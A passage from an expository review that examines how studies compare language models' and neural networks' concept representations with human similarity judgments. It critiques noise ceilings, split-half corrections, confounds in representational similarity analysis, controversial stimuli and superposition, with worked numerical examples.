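Pythia's developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. At the first checkpoint, after a single training step, the models had many experts, but the overlaps did not correlate significantly with human judgments. The sentences were just as human-like at that point, so they can't produce the match on their own. The correlation grew as training went on. The match therefore depends on something the models learned, though this could still be fairly shallow, such as recognising words to do with pets.

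The large number of experts at the first checkpoint is puzzling. The paper explains it as capacity set aside for later learning, but one training step barely changes the weights, and networks with random weights usually had no experts. The difference may come from how the researchers set up the random networks. Either way, having many experts doesn't show that a model has learned any concepts.

In another test, the researchers took ten categories with four members each, such as "animal" with cat, dog, cheetah and horse. On average, 2.24 per cent of the expert neurons found for a category's members were experts on all four. Of these shared neurons, 58 per cent were also experts on the category's name. For random groupings, such as "animal" with jacket, liver, doctor and red, the figures were 0.01 per cent and 6 per cent.

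The random groupings are a weak baseline, since any model that can tell animals from clothes would beat them. The results for single categories are more informative. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the end of training, 84 per cent of the common neurons for vehicles were also experts on the category's name, compared with only 15 per cent for occupations. "Doctor", "teacher", "driver" and "musician" are all occupations, but people seldom use the word "occupation" when they write about them. This again suggests that the overlaps depend at least partly on how words are used together.

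The same test shows how early the pattern appears. Averaged over the ten categories, the share for the 1-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

| Training step | Common neurons that are also experts on the category's name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 512 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 60% |
| 143,000 (end of training) | 64% |

Almost all of the change took place in the first 3 per cent of training. But until about step 36,000, the set of experts on a given concept overlapped little from one of the checkpoints studied to the next. The paper takes this low overlap as a sign that the model had not yet acquired knowledge of word meanings, which is hard to reconcile with the 60 per cent at step 4,000. A more natural reading is that the relations between concepts settled long before the neurons that carry them did. A similarity score records only distances, so it can't detect changes in which neurons are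 experts.

Earlier steering experiments found that activating a concept's expert neurons makes a model more likely to write about that concept, while activating other neurons does not. So the experts affect what the model writes, which no correlation with MEN could have established.

The paper found similar patterns of experts in its smallest and largest models, although the largest has about 170 times as many parameters. It acknowledges that the task may be too simple to tell the models apart. It tested only everyday concepts that a single word can name, and left concepts related to human values, such as "toxicity" and "helpfulness", for later work.

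## Other comparisons with human judgments, and what their ceilings measure

Researchers also compare language models with people's odd-one-out choices, judgments of how typical an item is of its category, ratings of whole sentences and answers to reasoning problems. These studies usually report a human figure beside the model's score, and many call it a noise ceiling or an upper bound. But the figure may measure how often two people agree, how consistently a system repeats its own answers, or how well some other model did. Several of these figures don't limit what a model can score.

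### Why agreement between people is not the limit

Suppose that people see the words "penguin", "robin" and "seal" and pick the odd one out. Sixty per cent pick the seal, 30 per cent the robin and 10 per cent the penguin. Two people agree if both pick the seal, both the robin or both the penguin, so they agree

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

or 46 per cent of the time. A model that always picks the seal agrees with a person 60 per cent of the time. No model that gives everyone the same answer can do better, so the noise ceiling is 60 per cent. *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy* defines the ceiling in this way, as the best accuracy that is possible on new choices, given the noise in people's judgments.

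A model that picked the seal 60 per cent of the time and the robin 30 per cent, exactly as people do, would match a given person's answer only 46 per cent of the time. A cruder model that always picked the seal would do better, matching 60 per cent of the time. A model's score therefore depends partly on how much randomness the researchers allow in its answers.

Agreement equals the ceiling in one special case. If people are unanimous about some triplets and guess blindly on the rest, the best predictor can't do better than guess on the rest either. In general, if two people agree at an average rate of *A* when there are three options, the ceiling lies between *A* and

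(1 + √(6*A* − 2)) / 3.

For an agreement of 46 per cent, that is between 46 and 62 per cent. With two options and an agreement of *A*, the upper figure is (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) fitted an embedding to human choices and used the average agreement between people as the benchmark. The embedding matched it, predicting new choices with 75 per cent accuracy. But with two options per choice, 75 per cent agreement means that the ceiling could have been anywhere from 75 to 85 per cent. The embedding may have predicted as well as possible, or it may have fallen up to 10 percentage points short.

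Some studies report only the agreement between people and a model. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, 18 people and GPT-4o judged 1,193 triplets of objects made of different materials. GPT-4o and the people gave the same answer 47 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33 per cent. If the people were as divided as in the penguin example, GPT-4o would match their answers about as often as another person would, but still fall well short of the ceiling. If the people nearly always agreed with each other, 47 per cent would be a poor result.

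To estimate the ceiling, researchers need many answers to the same triplet. The simplest method is to count how many people gave the most common answer, but this overestimates the ceiling, as the upper bound in representational similarity analysis does. If 25 people guess at random among three options, the most common answer will get about 43 per cent of the votes by luck, although the true ceiling is 33 per cent. When one answer is a clear favourite, as in the penguin example, the error with 25 answers is under half a percentage point. Researchers can remove the bias by finding the favourite in one half of the answers and counting how often it occurs in the other half.

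### A ceiling for each system's own choices

The largest collection of human odd-one-out choices covers 1,854 everyday objects and has 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 online workers. Asking about every possible triplet would take 1.06 billion judgments, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023).

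In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to two models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Gemini saw pictures, as the people had, while ChatGPT read short descriptions. They fitted a separate embedding to the choices made by the people and by each model. Each embedding describes every object with 66 numbers, one per dimension. None of the numbers is negative and most are close to zero, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. For example, one dimension is high for animals and another is high for food.

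To predict a choice, the method multiplies two objects' numbers dimension by dimension and adds up the products, which gives the similarity *s* of the pair. The probability that this pair stays together, leaving the third object as the odd one out, is *e*^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three pairs. Du and colleagues then tested each embedding on choices they had held back:

| Whose choices | Accuracy of the embedding | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling | Share after subtracting chance |
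|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 86% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95% | 91% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between blind guessing and the human ceiling each embedding closes. It is needed because guessing is right a third of the time, which is already half of the ceiling.

Every row compares a system with itself. The embedding in the Gemini row was fitted to Gemini's choices and predicts Gemini's choices. The ceiling measures how consistently Gemini answered when shown the same 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times. The 86 per cent figure therefore measures how well 66 dimensions summarise Gemini's behaviour. Du and colleagues repeat the figure in their discussion, just after writing that the models developed conceptual representations similar to those of humans, so a reader could easily mistake it for a measure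 of similarity to people.

The ceilings for the two models are also surprisingly low, given that Du and colleagues set the randomness of the models' answers close to zero. If the models were more consistent than these ceilings suggest, the embeddings captured a smaller share of what was predictable than it appears.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, report both kinds of figure for the same human data. Their embedding of the human choices captured 91 per cent of the explainable variance in how similar people find the objects. The similarity matrices for people and for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, correlated at 0.55, which is about 30 per cent of the variance. The human and network embeddings were both good summaries of their own data, but people relied mostly on what objects are,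 while the network relied more on how they look.

A model's accuracy at predicting human choices can be compared directly with the human ceiling. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a model trained on some of these choices predicts others with 61.7 per cent accuracy, against a ceiling of 66.67 per cent.

### Comparing the models with people

Du and colleagues compared the models with people on every possible triplet of 48 of the objects. They turned the choices into similarity matrices, correlated each model's matrix with the human one, and divided the result by the square root of the product of the two split-half correlations. This is Spearman's correction for attenuation, but the paper's formula leaves out the Spearman-Brown step, which would adjust the split-half correlations to the full set of choices. The matrices in the numerator are based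 on all the choices and the reliabilities on only half of them, so the corrected figure is too high.

The size of the error depends on how noisy the halves are. Suppose a model and people correlate at 0.60. If the split-half correlations are both 0.80, the paper's formula gives 0.75, but the correct value is 0.68. If both are 0.95, it gives 0.63 instead of 0.62.

Compared individually, 31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. This threshold is low, since dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variance. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked, while the models drew finer distinctions among kinds of food and clothing.

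For two open models, Du and colleagues could also compare the odd-one-out answers with distances between the internal activations. The matrix from Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with the human matrix at 0.70, but the one from its activations did so at only 0.42. The answers and activations correlated with each other at 0.38. For the language model Llama 3.1, answers and activations matched people about equally well, at 0.51 and 0.49, but correlated with each other at only 0.55. The activations for Qwen2-VL came from the part that processes images, which may explain some of its gap. Even so, finding human-like answers does not show that a model's activations are arranged in a human-like way.

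Suresh and colleagues had found earlier that people's answers show much the same conceptual structure whether they list features, judge triplets or rate pairs, but that the structure in a language model's answers changes with the task. A model's score from one task may therefore not carry over to another.

### Steered models and a strong model as the upper bound

Researchers can steer a model through its prompt or weights as well as its activations. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested whether steering also makes a model's judgments more like people's. They used 46 roughly round plants and artefacts of very different sizes. They gave people and two Gemma 2 models one object and asked which of two others was closer to it, either in size or in kind. They designed the triplets so that the two questions always had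 different right answers.

They steered the models with prompts, with two kinds of vector and with features from sparse autoencoders. They used each set of choices to draw a two-dimensional map of the objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one and calculated *R*², the share of the variance that matched.

Prompting gave the most accurate answers, and some methods were as accurate as people. But none of the methods produced maps that closely resembled the human ones, and the resemblance was weakest for size. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people judging size can't fully ignore what kind of thing an object is, whereas a well-prompted model can. If so, the models' maps differed from the human ones because the models were better at judging size alone.

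The human reference line in this study is the accuracy with which maps fitted to human choices predict those choices. The map comparison has no such line, so its scores are hard to judge. With a neutral prompt, the models' maps had an *R*² of 0.50 with the human map for kind and 0.02 with the one for size. The 0.50 might be half of what is possible or nearly all of it, and the 0.02 is poor unless the human size map is mostly noise. The researchers could find out by splitting the human choices in half, fitting a map to each half and comparing the two maps in the same way.

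A larger study, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), compared 77 open models with the human choices about everyday objects. Each model judged 35,000 triplets drawn from 128 objects, and the researchers compared the resulting 30-dimensional maps with one based on the 12,340 people's choices. They used the score of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, as an approximate upper bound, but several of the open models scored higher.

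This is unsurprising, because one model's score doesn't limit another's. GPT-5.4 does well on benchmarks that reward correct answers, but those benchmarks don't require it to judge the similarity of objects as people do. FastText, which like GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did notably well, much as GloVe did on the MEN word pairs.

The study's main purpose was to compare the models with each other, which requires no ceiling because the human data were the same for all of them. Training models to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of human-like maps, and raised *R*² by about 0.13 after the researchers controlled for the models' other differences. But GPT-5.4's score doesn't show how close the best models came to people.

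### Typicality within a category

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists have collected such typicality ratings since the 1970s. Comparing a model with these ratings tests finer distinctions than checking whether it separates birds from furniture.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared these ratings with features from sparse autoencoders. They gave a language model sentences such as "This is a robin" and recorded which features were active on the last word. They measured the similarity of "robin" to "bird" by the overlap between the two words' sets of features, using the Jaccard measure that ExpertLens applies to neurons. They then ranked the members of each category by similarity to the category's name and compared this ranking with the human one.

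The rank correlations varied around zero for most categories, and noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain this. The exact ceiling matters little for scores this close to zero. Even if the ratings had a reliability of only 0.50, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.42 on average.

The features did recover the categories to some extent, though slightly less well than the model's ordinary activations. A study that mixed birds with furniture could therefore report a fairly good correlation with human judgments even if the model didn't order the items within either group as people do. The poor match on typicality doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are at fault, because ordinary activations also matched typicality poorly in an earlier experiment by Shani and colleagues, which Bolik and colleagues followed. The overlap between "robin" and "bird" may depend on how people use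 the two words as well as on how typical robins are.

A second experiment did find a problem with the sets of features. Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. Some of the features for "shovel" switched off when "yellow" was added, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. A change in wording that people would consider minor may therefore reduce the overlap between two sets.

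### Figurative language and split groups

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 211 students and several language models to rate 240 sentences. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, such as "This food is gas", along with altered versions that no longer had the intended meaning. Raters answered 40 questions about each sentence, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each student rated about 32 sentences, so about 28 students rated each sentence.

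The researchers compared people's ratings with each model's in two ways. To measure what they call surface similarity, they averaged the ratings over all sentences of one type and correlated the 40 human averages with the model's. To measure representational similarity, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space, measured the distances between the points, and correlated the human distances with the model's. GPT-4 came closest to people on both measures. When it was prompted to give a number and a one-sentence reason, its distances correlated with the human ones at 0.60 to 0.85, depending on the type of sentence.

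Bollepally and colleagues computed an upper bound by randomly dividing the students into two groups and correlating the groups' distances. They report the correlation as 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's best score falls clearly short of the upper bound if the first range is right, but equals it if the second is.

Both ranges come from half-samples, so neither is the ceiling for a model. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula and then taking the square root gives the approximate ceiling for comparing a model with all the students.

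| Correlation between the two groups | Reliability with all students | Ceiling for a model | Explainable variance explained at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 84% |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 74% |

GPT-4 falls short in every row, so the conclusion that the models differ from people survives, and the correct ceiling makes it stronger.

The paper's wider conclusion, that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations, goes beyond its data, because both measures use the models' ratings, not their activations. The surface measure averages over a whole type of sentence, which removes many differences between individual sentences, so it is an easier test of the same outputs.

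Comparing an average of people with a single model can also mislead because averaging pulls extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale, which brings the sentences closer together. The human sentences, based on the average ratings of 28 people, lay closer together than any model's. Bollepally and colleagues interpret this as a more compact organisation of meaning, but a single student's sentences might be as spread out as a model's.

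### Domains hidden by an average

People know how pleasant a word is, how easily they can picture it, what the thing it names feels like and how they would move to use it. Psychologists collect ratings of such properties for thousands of words and publish them as norms. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. One of their sources, the Glasgow Norms, has ratings from 829 people.

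The models recovered the features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) used the same number of words and divided the ratings into five domains: emotion, salience, mental visualisation, sensory experience and motor experience. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aligned strongly with people in the first three domains, but less so in the sensory and motor domains.

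An overall score would hide differences in how well models capture each domain of word meaning. Suppose one model correlates with human judgments at 0.90 on emotion and 0.30 on movement, and another at 0.60 on both. The average correlation is 0.60 for each model. If the ceiling is 0.95 in both domains, the first model explains 90 per cent of the explainable variance for emotion and 10 per cent for movement, while the second explains 40 per cent for each.

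Each domain also needs its own ceiling. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 models with people and found that the models matched human judgments better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. The models may represent animals less well, or the human judgments about animals may be noisier. A separate ceiling for each domain would help to tell these explanations apart.

Averaging may also explain why studies disagree about whether training models on images makes them match people better. The 2023 paper on embodiment links GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to its visual training, which seemed to help with touch and mental imagery as well as sight. Du and colleagues found more human-like dimensions in Gemini, which was given pictures, than in ChatGPT. But among the 77 models, Studdiford and colleagues found that those trained on images matched people slightly less well after controlling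 for other differences. That study included few image-trained models and used one overall score for each, so losses elsewhere could have offset a gain on sensory features. The other two comparisons are limited too, because the models in each differ in much more than visual training.

### Predicting individual people's answers

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, use a better human benchmark than most. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often miss that the soup is not on the stove. Participants were right 71 per cent of the time overall, and Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, was right 61 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent but resembled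 people less, because they avoided many of the mistakes people make.

The researchers divided the problems into 22 groups by topic and format. Within each group, they left out one person at a time and measured how well the other participants' average answers and Gemma's answers each predicted that person's answers. Comparing Gemma with an average of many people sets a far more demanding standard than comparing it with one other person.

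According to Studdiford and Lupyan, Gemma did as well as people in 15 of the 22 groups, in the sense that the human average was not significantly better there. The study had 433 problems, or about 20 per group. A correlation across 20 items can easily be off by 0.2, so some of the 15 may not be close matches.

The study also tested whether people's mistakes were just lapses of attention. A second group of 70 people saw some problems twice. Their scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and the odds of getting a problem wrong the second time were almost four times as high if they had got it wrong the first time. Many of the errors were therefore stable, but data from a single session can't distinguish a stable error that only some people make from noise.

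### When disagreement is not noise

Similarity judgments can also contain stable differences between people. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Martí, Wu and colleagues asked people about the similarity and features of common animals and American politicians. They grouped people who answered alike, then estimated how many versions of each concept exist in the population, using a statistical method that ecologists developed to estimate the number of species in an area. They found at least ten to thirty versions of the meaning of even common nouns. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others shared their version.

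The penguin example can therefore be interpreted in two ways. Each person may waver, picking the seal 60 per cent of the time, the robin 30 per cent and the penguin 10 per cent. Or 60 per cent of people may always pick the seal, 30 per cent always the robin and 10 per cent always the penguin. In both cases, two different people agree 46 per cent of the time, and a model that gives everyone the same answer can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. But if people never waver, a model that knew who was answering could be right every time. Asking the same people again would show which interpretation is correct, because people who waver would repeat their own answer only 46 per cent of the time.

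The same is true of ratings. In the earlier example with 20 raters, the signal had a variance of 1 and each rater's noise had a variance of 3. Suppose that 1 of those 3 is the rater's own lasting view of the words and only 2 is random. The figures calculated from a single session don't change. Two raters' answers still correlate at 0.25, and a perfect model of what they share still correlates with one rater's answers at 0.50. But if a rater did the task again, their two sets of answers would correlate at 0.50, and a perfect model of that rater would correlate with either set at 0.71.

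As the number of raters grows, random noise and personal views both average out, and the ceiling for the group mean approaches 1. But the group mean still correlates with any one person's noise-free view at only √(1/2), or about 0.71. A model that reached this ceiling would capture everything people have in common but only half of the variance in what a typical person means by the words.

The average may even describe a concept that nobody holds. If half of people rate the difference between a penguin and a robin as 2 out of 10, because both are birds, and the other half rate it as 8, because only the robin flies, the average is 5. A model that rates the difference as 5 would match the average exactly and score higher than a model that perfectly reproduced one group's concept.

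None of this matters for a claim about what English speakers share. But to claim that a model's concept of a penguin matches a person's as well as another person's would, researchers need data from individuals, preferably collected twice. They could then report how well people agree with themselves as well as with each other, and calculate a separate ceiling for each group that shares a version of the concept.

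## Controlled tests of whether equal similarity means equal concepts

If a study avoids all the errors described so far and a model reaches the ceiling, the model's distances between concepts match the human ones as closely as the data can show. But the model could still derive those distances from different properties of things than people do. To test this, researchers have built networks with known features, chosen items on which rival models disagree, and removed a feature to see how far the score falls.

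### Different features, same distances

Imagine one system that records only how big things are and another that records only how loud they are, both on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Loudness | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

If the distance between two things is the difference between their scores, both systems put cat and dog 1 apart and car and bus 2 apart, and they agree on the other four pairs too. Their dissimilarity matrices are identical and correlate at 1, although the systems have no feature in common. If people judged these four things by size alone, the loudness system would score as well as a perfect model, so comparing its score with the noise ceiling could not reveal the difference.

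Replacing the dog and the car with an alarm clock (size 1, loudness 9) and a sofa (size 7, loudness 1) lowers the correlation between the two matrices from 1 to −0.47, although neither system has changed. Size and loudness were *confounded* in the original list, meaning they varied together, and the new items separate them.

### Networks that rely on one pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced this effect deliberately. They started with two systems that compared points on a plane, one by the straight-line distance between them and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points clustered around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters were far apart and in different directions from the origin, so the systems' matrices correlated highly. The correlation was low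 when the points clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart but lie in the same direction.

They then trained copies of the image network VGG-16 to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and aeroplanes. One version learned from ordinary photographs. For the others, the researchers changed one pixel in every photograph, in a different position for each category, so that the position gave away the answer. These networks came to rely completely on the pixel, sorting the altered photographs perfectly but performing near chance without it. The ordinary network did equally well with or without the pixel.

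The researchers also controlled how far apart the ten pixel positions were. In one condition, they placed pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar, and the pixel distances correlated with the network's distances between categories at over 0.90. On the altered photographs, the pixel networks from this condition came close to the noise ceiling, matching the ordinary network about as well as another ordinary network would. The scores were much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated or opposite to the ordinary network's distances.

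Moving the pixels changed the scores so much that the pixel networks had probably learned quite different representations from the ordinary one, and did not differ only in the last step, which turns a representation into an answer.

Brain recordings gave a similar result. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings of responses to 3,200 pictures in eight categories from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, and marked each picture with a small white patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs (*p* = 0.38 for the difference). That comparison used average distances between categories. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, compared all 3,200 pictures individually, and the patch network scored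 higher than the ordinary one.

In these experiments, the researchers fitted the pixel or patch positions to the matrix they wanted to match, and a natural confound is unlikely to fit so well. Their last experiment is more worrying because they placed the pixels by hand, without looking at any brain data. They used pictures of faces, bodies and objects and followed only the obvious hierarchy, putting the pixels for living things near each other and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained this way matched scans of human inferior temporal cortex about as well as ordinary networks did (*p* = 0.65), and significantly better than networks trained with randomly placed pixels.

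The scores may not be exactly equal, but close scores are enough here. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy as the categories, such as colour or texture, could produce a good match. Word lists have the same weakness, since words with similar meanings also tend to occur in the same texts.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether confounds produced the matches between networks and brains in published studies. Confounds are hard to find in natural photographs because the photographs differ in so many ways at once.

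Researchers can correct for some confounds. Inputs that are alike tend to remain alike inside any network, even one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts similarity scores for this. In the first layer of an image network, the adjusted score was 0.43 between two random networks and 0.72 between a trained network and the same network after further training. But the correction only works for similarities that the researcher has measured, so it would probably have missed the single pixel, which hardly changes how alike two photographs are.

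### Are the distances themselves the concept?

Some philosophers, called *holists*, would say that two systems with the same distances have the same concepts by definition, because a concept is nothing more than its relations to other concepts. The supplement traces the dispute to the 1990s, when Paul Churchland proposed comparing two people's concepts by their positions in a space of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that the same position can mean different things. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Their concepts would have the same position even though they think of dogs quite differently.

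Even under holism, however, a high score doesn't establish that two systems have the same concepts. Holism requires the relations to agree across all items, and a study measures only a few dozen or a few hundred. In the example of size and loudness, a perfect match disappeared when two of the four items changed.

### Items that make models disagree

If several explanations fit the ordinary items, researchers can look for items on which they conflict. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) did this with models that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. Nearly all the digit models were very accurate on ordinary test images, so those images gave little reason to prefer one over another.

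To make a controversial image, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until, for example, model A classified it as a 7 and not a 3, while model B classified it as a 3 and not a 7. They scored each image by the lowest of the four probabilities that the models gave to these classifications. If A gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 and the 3 a probability of 0.02, and B gives the 3 a probability of 0.90 and the 7 a probability of 0.15, the four figures are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, so the score is 0.85. Images needed a score of at least 0.75 to count as controversial. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so their answers always count against at least one.

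Thirty people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, rating how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. The nine models now differed clearly in how well they predicted these ratings. Two models trained only to label digits would often confidently assign different digits to the same image, even though it looked like meaningless noise to people. The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, and it classified a new image by finding the digit most likely to have produced it. All nine models scored significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

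On the ordinary digits alone, the models trained only to label digits predicted people's answers better than the overall winner did. An experiment without controversial images would have favoured the wrong kind of model, at least judged by how well a model copes with unfamiliar images. In a second experiment, with seven models of small photographs and 60 people, the best model overall was again not the best on ordinary photographs, and no model reached the ceiling.

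The images in these experiments were strange, and someone who cares only about ordinary photographs might not mind a model that fails on them. But researchers can also find controversial items among realistic images. The 2026 face study described earlier used computer-generated faces that people could easily recognise as faces, and these images still distinguished between networks that had seemed equally good on random pairs.

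The same approach would suit word similarity. GloVe and the best ExpertLens model correlate with the MEN scores at 0.798 and 0.79. If the noise ceiling is 0.93, they correlate with the noise-free human scores at about *a* = 0.86 and *b* = 0.85. The lowest correlation they could then have with each other is

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≈ 0.46.

Two methods that look equally human-like could disagree about many pairs of words. Asking people about the pairs on which the methods disagree most would be more informative than adding another thousand pairs chosen without regard to either method.

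### Is beating other models enough?

Many researchers who build models of vision accept that the models have serious faults but think that comparison is the way to improve them. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) wrote *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* in reply to Bowers and others' broader critique of neural networks as models of human vision, not to the pixel experiments. They argue that the failure of one network refutes only that network, since neural networks in general can implement any computation. Large sets of natural images test models under realistic conditions, controlled experiments test specific hypotheses, and a good model should do well on both kinds of test. They recommend comparing many models and reporting failures as well as successes.

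*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, describes the objection that one model may predict human data better than another even though neither works as people do. Bowers and colleagues argue that many celebrated similarities between networks and people come from studies that would not have exposed a false claim of similarity.

Both sides in this exchange want tests that a wrong model is likely to fail, such as those using controversial images. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for experiments that alter images to remove confounds. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a relative success shows. It can show that one account is better than another, but being the best of nine models doesn't establish the absolute claim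 that a model has human concepts.

### Removing concreteness

Researchers can also keep the same items, remove a feature from the model, and measure its score again. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, did this with concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive (high for "table" and low for "justice").

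The researchers chose 40 German nouns, which make 9,880 possible triplets. Forty people each picked the odd one out in 247 of the triplets, so each triplet had one answer. Every pair of words appeared in 38 triplets, and the researchers measured the pair's similarity by how often people kept the two words together. Afterwards, the same people rated how concrete each word was.

The researchers compared the human matrix with embeddings from five language models. Two of these, fastText and word2vec, are fixed word vectors like GloVe. BERT and GPT-2 are early language models that process words in context, but the researchers used only their input embeddings, which context does not affect.

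To remove concreteness, they used several hundred other words to learn how a word's embedding changes with its concreteness. They then predicted this part of the embedding for each of the 40 nouns and subtracted it. The correlations with the human matrix fell by 20.6 per cent on average:

| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.51 |
| BERT large | 0.37 |
| BERT base | 0.24 |
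| GPT-2 | 0.14 |

The largest drop was 26 per cent, for word2vec, which leaves a correlation of about 0.39. As controls, the researchers removed word frequency, word length and spelling similarity in the same way. Each removal changed the scores by less than 8 per cent, so the drop wasn't just a result of taking something out of the embeddings.

Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. Their data support the first claim better than the second. About four fifths of the correlation remained after the study controlled for concreteness, so the models and people must share something else, and the study tested only a handful of candidates. Some concreteness probably remained too, because the method removes only what varies linearly with concreteness and used automatic ratings that correlated with the participants' own at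 0.86.

It is also hard to say that concreteness itself was responsible. Across these nouns, a word's concreteness correlated at 0.93 with its imageability, or how easily people can picture it, so the two are almost impossible to separate. Removing imageability instead of concreteness had a smaller effect, but it was still significant for four of the five models.

The choice of words also matters. The researchers took nouns from a cluster of related words and deliberately included some very concrete and some very abstract ones. With so much variation, concreteness had a good chance of influencing the score. In a list of 40 animals, it could hardly have had any effect.

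In the study, a matrix built only from concreteness ratings correlated with the human matrix at 0.53 after the researchers controlled for frequency, length and spelling, which is as high as the best language model's score. One number per word matched people's judgments about as well as a list of several hundred, even though a concreteness rating for "table" is not a concept of a table. Any study that reports a match with people could include such simple matrices as baselines, then remove the strongest of them from the model.

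### Same features, different distances

Confounds can make different systems look alike, but two systems with the same features can also look different if they arrange those features differently. A network often has more features to represent than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several features, which is called *superposition*.

Suppose two networks represent three features, "animal", "vehicle" and "food", with only two neurons. Each feature is a direction in the plane that the two neurons define:

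| | animal | vehicle | food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0° | 90° | 45° |
| Network B | 0° | 45° | 90° |

Both networks distinguish all three features perfectly when only one is present at a time. But food lies between animals and vehicles in network A, while vehicles lie between animals and food in network B. The cosines for animals and vehicles, animals and food, and vehicles and food are 0, 0.71 and 0.71 in network A, and 0.71, 0 and 0.71 in network B. The two sets of cosines correlate at −0.50.

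Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how large this effect can be. If two networks compress the same *n* uncorrelated features into *m* neurons each, using unrelated random arrangements, their expected similarity is about

*m* / (*m* + *n*).

With 1,000 features, the similarity is 0.33 for networks with 500 neurons and only 0.09 for networks with 100, even though the networks represent exactly the same things. The features may still be recoverable from 100 neurons. If only ten features are active at a time, the threshold Liu and colleagues use for exact recovery is about 46 neurons.

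In simulations by Liu and colleagues, two networks that shared only some of their features could score as more similar than two that shared all of them, if the second pair had to fit its features into fewer neurons. When they trained sparse autoencoders to recover the features, similarity rose to nearly 1 wherever the features could be recovered. Similarity also increased in real vision and language models when they compared autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

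Random arrangements are the worst case. Networks that learn from similar data may arrange their features similarly, and real features are usually correlated. Sparse autoencoders also do not always improve the match with people. In the typicality study described earlier, their features recovered human categories slightly less well than ordinary activations did.

Methods that match individual neurons have the same problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to one feature and a neuron in another network that responds equally to that feature and two others. The two neurons correlate at only 1/√3, or 0.58. In small networks trained from different starting points to represent 64 features, almost no neuron had a counterpart in another network that mixed the shared features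 similarly.

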